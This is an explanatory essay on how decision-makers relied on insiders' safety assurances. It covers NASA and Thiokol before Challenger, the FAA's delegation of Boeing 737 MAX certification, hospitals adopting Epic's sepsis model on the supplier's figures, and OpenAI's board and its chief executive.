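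At five in the morning, William Lucas, Marshall's director, asked how the matter had ended. He learned that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, and he saw Kilminster's signed fax. He did not pass this on because he was not in the decision chain. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were opposed. Aldrich and Moore told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of Kennedy. NASA had asked everyone involved to call if the weather raised a problem, so Aldrich had some reason to take silence as good news, but he would have heard nothing about the joint whether or not it was sound.

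No one had invited a safety or reliability engineer to the conference call. According to the Online Ethics Center, the Commission learned of the call from McDonald.

### The flights missing from the comparison

The people on the call compared the temperatures of flights on which field-joint O-rings had suffered damage. The damage had occurred at everything from 53°F to 75°F, so there seemed to be no pattern. But they had left out the flights without damage. As the Rogers Commission found when it put them back, rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (One of those twenty should not really count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

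If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random draw from the 23 with known results. The chance that all four cold flights would be among them is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

Mulloy could reasonably have objected that all four cold flights came after a change in the leak test. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to check the joint for leaks. From early 1984 they used a higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. The engineers also may not have had the results of the flight two weeks earlier, on 12 January 1986. The table allows for both problems.

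| Flights counted | Cold flights with damage | Warm flights with damage | Chance that all the cold flights would have damage if temperature made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with known results | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 250 |
| Only those at the higher test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 90 |
| All except the flight of 12 January 1986 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 77 |

The odds look slightly better than they should because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known. The pattern still holds despite both objections.

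In their 1989 paper *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure at different temperatures. They fitted a curve relating the chance of O-ring damage to temperature, then estimated how often damage would lead to complete failure of the joint. At 31°F, the forecast temperature they used for the launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure at no less than about 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. The 13 per cent is a rough figure, since it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and very few rings had come close to failing completely.

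Nobody could reasonably have expected the engineers to do all this in six hours. The simple count of flights takes only a few minutes, provided one has the temperatures. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts, which, as Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* recounts, listed the damage by launch date instead of by temperature. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers did not have the temperatures Tufte plotted, and that he had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the point about the data is serious. Thiokol would have needed to calculate the joint temperatures from the weather before each launch, including the launches with no damage.

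Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made leaks more likely, and by August it had listed every case of ring damage for NASA headquarters. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol ever analysed the whole flight history by temperature, though they could have done so at any time in the year before the launch. NASA also had little interest in statistical analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything."

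### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in the loss of the shuttle and its crew at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

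The 24 flights before the Challenger accident were too few to show whose estimate of the risk was right. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would be safe. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which favours the engineers' estimate.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to convince the government that NASA was reliable so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

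### Did the managers know?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission also held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That finding leaves open whether the managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule or misjudged the evidence.

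Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a study by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that there was no such gamble. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the launch mainly by two processes. The first is "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept something that breaks their own original standards, because each step looks reasonable given the last. The second is "structural secrecy", in which hierarchy, specialisation and reporting rules can keep information from the people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it.

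The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches, and NASA kept flying. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches and had shown in the laboratory that one could still seal after losing 0.095, so NASA accepted further erosion on a margin of about 5 per cent. Then in April 1985 a ring in another type of booster joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy responded with a formal "launch constraint", which required him to deal with the problem before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. Psychologists have since found a similar effect in experiments on near misses.

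Good evidence also points to structural secrecy. In February 1985 Marshall reviewed an 18-page analysis of ring damage that listed cold as a cause of leaks. The version that reached headquarters was a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. A cover-up seems unlikely, because Mulloy had demanded a full history of the damage and had presented the warning about cold to his superiors at Marshall.

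Vaughan's account fits Thiokol's engineers less well, because they had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed field joint could kill people, and by the end of the year Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seal. Structure alone also doesn't explain why Aldrich never heard of the objection, since Reinartz's deputy had told Reinartz to pass it on. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and it had not done so.

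There are also clear signs of schedule and commercial pressure. Mulloy's remark about April is one. Boisjoly had also warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it."

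Little evidence suggests that anyone at Marshall or Thiokol expected the launch to fail. Mulloy defended a technical case at length in front of more than 30 people, and Hardy said he would accept a recommendation from Thiokol not to launch. People who were knowingly risking the crew to save a few days would have had good reason to avoid doing either. Years of successful flights with damaged rings had probably convinced them that the joint was safe, and the schedule led them to demand far more evidence for stopping than for going ahead. Thiokol's managers are harder to excuse, because they had heard their own specialists object that evening and signed the recommendation without telling NASA that those specialists still disagreed.

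## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

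The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the MAX in March 2017. Most of the people checking Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees. The FAA never heard the doubts that Boeing's engineers had raised about MCAS, whereas NASA heard Thiokol's engineers object to the Challenger launch before Thiokol's managers overruled them.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it relies heavily on Boeing's internal documents, and two less political inquiries agree with it on the main points about MCAS.

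### Why Boeing checked its own aircraft

US law makes the FAA responsible for approving new aircraft but allows it to delegate certification work to qualified outsiders, which it has done for more than 50 years. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company, and a unit inside the company does the checking. At Boeing, the members of this unit were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they decided whether a design met the rules.

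The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers partly because it has too few engineers to examine everything, and hiring enough of them would be expensive. The manufacturer's engineers also know things about a new aircraft that nobody else does. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. Companies were meant to check the routine, well-understood parts of a design while the FAA concentrated on whatever was new or dangerous.

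In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilot when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

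The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and more than quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees, but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

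The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. That version used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

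### The four-second assumption

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a "catastrophic" failure, which normally means losing the aircraft. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation one step lower, as "hazardous", and therefore did not think a second sensor was necessary.

The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor within about four seconds.

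By November 2012, Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS, the MAX's automatic flight-control software, activated by mistake. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer who wrote up the session asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and raise the failure's severity rating, but Boeing kept it at "hazardous."

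Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would be slow, but enough to cast doubt on the four-second figure. If only one pilot in a hundred needed more than ten seconds, a test of two would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including such a pilot. Both were also test pilots assessing this very fault.

Six internal Boeing documents repeated the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018. Their wording barely changed after the 2016 redesign, although the simulator session took place more than three years before the redesign. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sending any of these documents to the FAA, and that the rules did not require it to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did nothing. That doesn't answer the criticism, because the rating depended on how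 often trained pilots would react too late, and the simulator result was evidence about that.

The FAA's guidance also assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found no studies to support this assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, pointed out that a failed sensor would set off several alarms as well as MCAS, and that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once.

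The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. The two pilots flying it needed a third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit as a passenger, to recognise the problem and tell them which switches to use. They used the switches and landed safely.

### Questions from Boeing's staff

Boeing's engineers asked about most of the weaknesses that later mattered:

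| Date | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Should Boeing rate the failure as catastrophic, because some pilots will react too slowly? | Boeing kept the lower rating. |
| December 2015 | Could the failure of a single sensor mislead MCAS? | Boeing kept the single-sensor design. |
| 15 June 2016 | What does MCAS do with faulty sensor data? | A colleague replied that it shuts down immediately. In both accidents it kept running. |
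| 16 June 2016 | Is repeated activation a safety problem? | A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. |

The engineer who asked about the single sensor was an authorised representative, and became concerned again in June 2016 after MCAS worked against a pilot on a test flight. At a meeting on 22 June, participants considered whether a false sensor reading could set MCAS off. They concluded that other systems would also react to the failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

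These messages were questions, less firm than Roger Boisjoly's objection to the Challenger launch. Colleagues answered them, sometimes wrongly, and no manager had to silence anyone. An authorised representative who was worried about the sensor could have told the FAA, but the House committee found no evidence that this happened. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second result and did not report it, though the rules did not require them to.

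Boeing's senior managers knew little more than the FAA. When Teal approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

Boeing also had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had placed firm orders for 200. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

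In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure makes representatives more likely to approve a faulty design, so the FAA should have treated each approval as weaker evidence of safety.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators that the system now worked at low speeds, and FAA staff were present when test pilots flew with the new version. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not described the change in the certification plans or in some of the safety documents. Separate groups in the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, which made the system's importance hard to see. The FAA uses "issue papers" to work through difficult points in a certification.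 The MAX had 88, and none was specifically about MCAS.

On 30 March 2016, within hours of the MCAS redesign's approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct failures in a system most of them had never heard of.

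Two of Boeing's safety analyses covered MCAS, and at first the FAA kept the right to approve both. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it sent the other back for corrections and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An internal FAA review in early 2019 also found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules. Boeing could truthfully have assured anyone who asked that the MAX had been through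 the proper process, but that would have been very little evidence that MCAS was safe.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, about six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer around 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people, if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

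The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying is easier to defend than it looks, because the estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet. If 5,000 aircraft, roughly the number Boeing had orders for, each flew for 30 years, they would fly for 150,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes would be one in every 10,000. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service that winter, so in three months they would fly for less than 100 aircraft-years. On these figures, the chance of another crash while the FAA waited for the fix was about 1 per cent.

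In late November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks. The FAA had issued an emergency directive on handling the fault, but had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the House committee that the single sensor and the missing risk assessment had not seriously concerned him, because the design relied on pilots to step in.

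But the MAX's record already suggested that the risk was higher than 1 per cent. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered no more than about 250 of the planes, gradually over 17 months, so the fleet had flown for less than 200 aircraft-years. If the true rate was one crash in 10,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early was at most 2 per cent. The fleet could have been unlucky, and one accident is very weak evidence about a rate, but it was still a good reason to ask what the low figure depended on.

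Any such figure must depend heavily on how many crews would react in time. On 17 December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not tested the combined effects of a sensor failure on pilots before certification, and had not reassessed MCAS after the redesign. The directive may have helped by reminding pilots what to do, but the FAA had no good evidence that they would do it quickly enough.

The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. In effect, critics had to show that the MAX was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger was. The lack of data about pilots' reactions should have counted against flying, because Boeing's case for MCAS depended on those reactions. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. Nine months later, Bahrami told the committee's staff that he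 was not familiar with the details of the 15-crash estimate.

### Judging people instead of machines

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of American airlines. From 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers did much of the certification work, the airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident in those nine years. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also made flying safer, so the record isn't due to delegation alone. But it makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general.

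The sociologist John Downer gave a more fundamental defence in 2010. He argued that written rules cannot settle whether a complicated machine is safe. Someone has to judge whether a test is realistic enough, or which failures are too unlikely to analyse, and this takes a familiarity with the machine that comes mainly from working on it. Regulators cannot acquire that familiarity from documents, so they judge whether the people who have it are competent and trustworthy. If Downer is right, a regulator would still depend on the manufacturer's engineers even if it had plenty of money and was free of industry influence.

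The four-second assumption is a good example of the kind of judgement Downer had in mind. But anyone at the FAA could have understood, without special familiarity, that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it had become four times as strong, and that a test pilot had failed to stop it in time. Downer's argument explains why the FAA had to trust Boeing's engineers on difficult questions, but it does not excuse the FAA's failure to obtain these simple facts.

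A regulator that judges people also needs to choose them carefully and make sure they can speak freely. The 2005 system made this harder. As early as 2011, the transport department's inspector general reported that the system had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who assessed aircraft on its behalf.

Keeping the work inside the FAA might not have prevented the MAX crashes. Bahrami's answer suggests that at least some senior officials shared Boeing's confidence in pilots, and an FAA engineer following the agency's own guidance could also have accepted the four-second figure. Delegation made it less likely that anyone would challenge the assumption, but even without it, the FAA would have needed someone willing to test the assumption.

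### The 2020 reform and delegation since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment.

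That last rule addresses the central mistake in the MCAS assessment if the FAA's review is independent. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's authorised employees had gained some protection but could still face retaliation, for example over pay.

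In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It returned part of this authority in September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Earlier that year the FAA had renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, so Boeing employees are still checking Boeing designs on the FAA's behalf in 2026.

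## A hospital sepsis predictor sold on its supplier's figures

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, and doctors often can't be sure who had sepsis until afterwards.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis earlier. Every 15 minutes it used each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and it could alert staff when the score reached a level chosen by the hospital. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using it. Epic told them its accuracy was 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard scale.

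The FAA depended on Boeing for most of its evidence about the 737 MAX, whereas hospitals could have checked Epic's figure against their own patients' records. Many adopted the model without doing so.

### What the accuracy figure measures

Epic's figure was an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

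An AUC of 0.76 means that the model ranks 76 per cent of pairs correctly, not that it is right about 76 per cent of patients. The figure is easily mistaken for a success rate. Tech Brew (2021), for example, reported Epic as saying that its algorithm could accurately flag sepsis 76 per cent of the time. The AUC takes no account of how common sepsis is or where a hospital sets the alert level, so a hospital cannot work out from it how many alerts will be false.

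### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee on machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, noticed that suppliers disclosed little about how well their AI tools worked. The health system already had a licence for Epic's sepsis model. Singh co-wrote *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63.

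The researchers also counted how many patients would have set off an alert at a score of 6, the level Michigan had adopted from within Epic's recommended range. Scaled down to a ward of 1,000 patients, their results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, or about eight for each case, and they would get no warning about the other 44 patients with sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every alert, they would need to assess 109 to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

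Patients with sepsis were about twice as likely to trigger an alert (33 per cent) as patients without it (17 per cent). An alert therefore raised the chance of sepsis from 7 per cent to only 12 per cent. The absence of an alert was even less informative, because 95 per cent of patients without one were free of sepsis, compared with 93 per cent of all patients.

Doctors had also given all but about five of the 22 patients antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis, without the model's help. The study's counts imply that the model flagged about 39 per cent of the septic patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only 21 per cent of those they treated late. Hospitals needed help with the patients treated late, but those cases may be harder for both doctors and software to spot.

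### How both figures could be honest

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives his explanation for the gap. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Epic had measured how well its model predicted sepsis that doctors recognised, but hospitals wanted warning of cases that doctors had not yet recognised.

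A later study shows how much the model's measured accuracy depends on when its scores are recorded. The model used orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered them. A test that counts every score would record a success, although the doctor had learned nothing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 patients at the same health system. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87, above the top of Epic's range. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

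The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's figures may have been right for the hospitals where it got them.

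### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used a low alert level, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the reply at length. A higher alert level would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it covers every possible alert level. Epic's point about tuning is fair, but it also means that hospitals should not have expected Epic's figures to hold without tuning the model locally.

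Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had cited the same figure as a sign of how little the model added. Those patients were one in every 38 flagged, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time each alert takes and whether staff keep responding. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

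Epic's better argument concerned patient outcomes. In replies quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, it cited research in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent and patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A model that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts remind staff to look for sepsis. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the 44 per cent came from comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved.

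### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes dealt with the main criticisms of the original.

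This time the supplier's figures held up. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, where Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The original model had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same health systems. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90. In a 2025 test in one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi had found AUCs of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old.

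Most alerts are still false. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The 60 per cent excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there.

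At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. At the alert threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, only 7 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis under the definition that gave 0.94. Just 1.2 per cent of all patients met that definition, so even a good model produced many false alarms for each real case. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

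By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Why hospitals had not checked, and what it costs

The model came with the record system, so a hospital could start using it with little work. The government also judged hospitals on how they handled sepsis, which gave them a reason to adopt such a tool. Regulators did not make up for the lack of local checks. MedCity News (2021) reported that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed many of the prediction models hospitals used.

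Epic said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula, and that its customer website gave accuracy figures and details of the training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A hospital could therefore learn a good deal about how the model worked without learning whether it was accurate for its own patients. Because hundreds of hospitals used the model, buyers may also have assumed that someone else had tested it.

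The most careful local check is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one across nine hospitals. They first matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it silently from March to August 2024 and compared its scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters. The main drawbacks of such a trial are months of delay and the time it takes from people who understand both hospital data and statistics.

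A rough check of the original model would have taken much less work, because the model needed no local training and hospitals using it already had its scores stored. By a standard formula for sampling error, 1,500 hospital stays, about 100 of them with sepsis, are enough to measure an AUC of 0.63 to within about 0.06, which would have ruled out Epic's 0.76. Michigan had that many stays in under two weeks. Someone would still have had to choose a definition of sepsis and extract the data, and a small hospital may have no one who can. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should support data scientists for this work, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

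### What suppliers must disclose

American rules on disclosure are about to become weaker. Since 1 January 2025, companies that supply AI tools with certified record systems have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each tool, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. These include the intended patients, the known risks, the training data and how the tool was validated externally, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The federal agency behind the rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and suppliers.

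With such a list, a buyer of the original sepsis model might have asked how Epic had defined sepsis, but would still have had to take Epic's word for the answer.

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a rule that ends the source attribute disclosures and suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, effective 28 December. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians did not engage with the information, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The American Hospital Association, which represents the buyers, had asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

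FDA requirements will still apply to some tools, and nondiscrimination law remains in force. Beyond that, what a supplier has to tell a hospital will depend largely on their contract. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for a contract that requires the same disclosures and allows time for a silent trial before committing to the tool.

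## Safety assurances and staff warnings at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation, and the non-profit's board still controls the business that grew out of it. Most of the directors have other jobs, and none of them build or test the AI models. They learn most of what they know about the company's safety work from the executives they supervise, and unlike the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, they have no records of their own to check the executives' claims against.

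### The board and its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

One of the three, Helen Toner, gave her account on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

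The new board replied by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. Two of the new directors added that ChatGPT ran on a model that had already been available for eight months.

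WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's account could both be right. Directors who repeatedly receive inaccurate information about safety processes may well lose trust in the person providing it, without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders have to rely on its account of what the lawyers found about Altman's candour.

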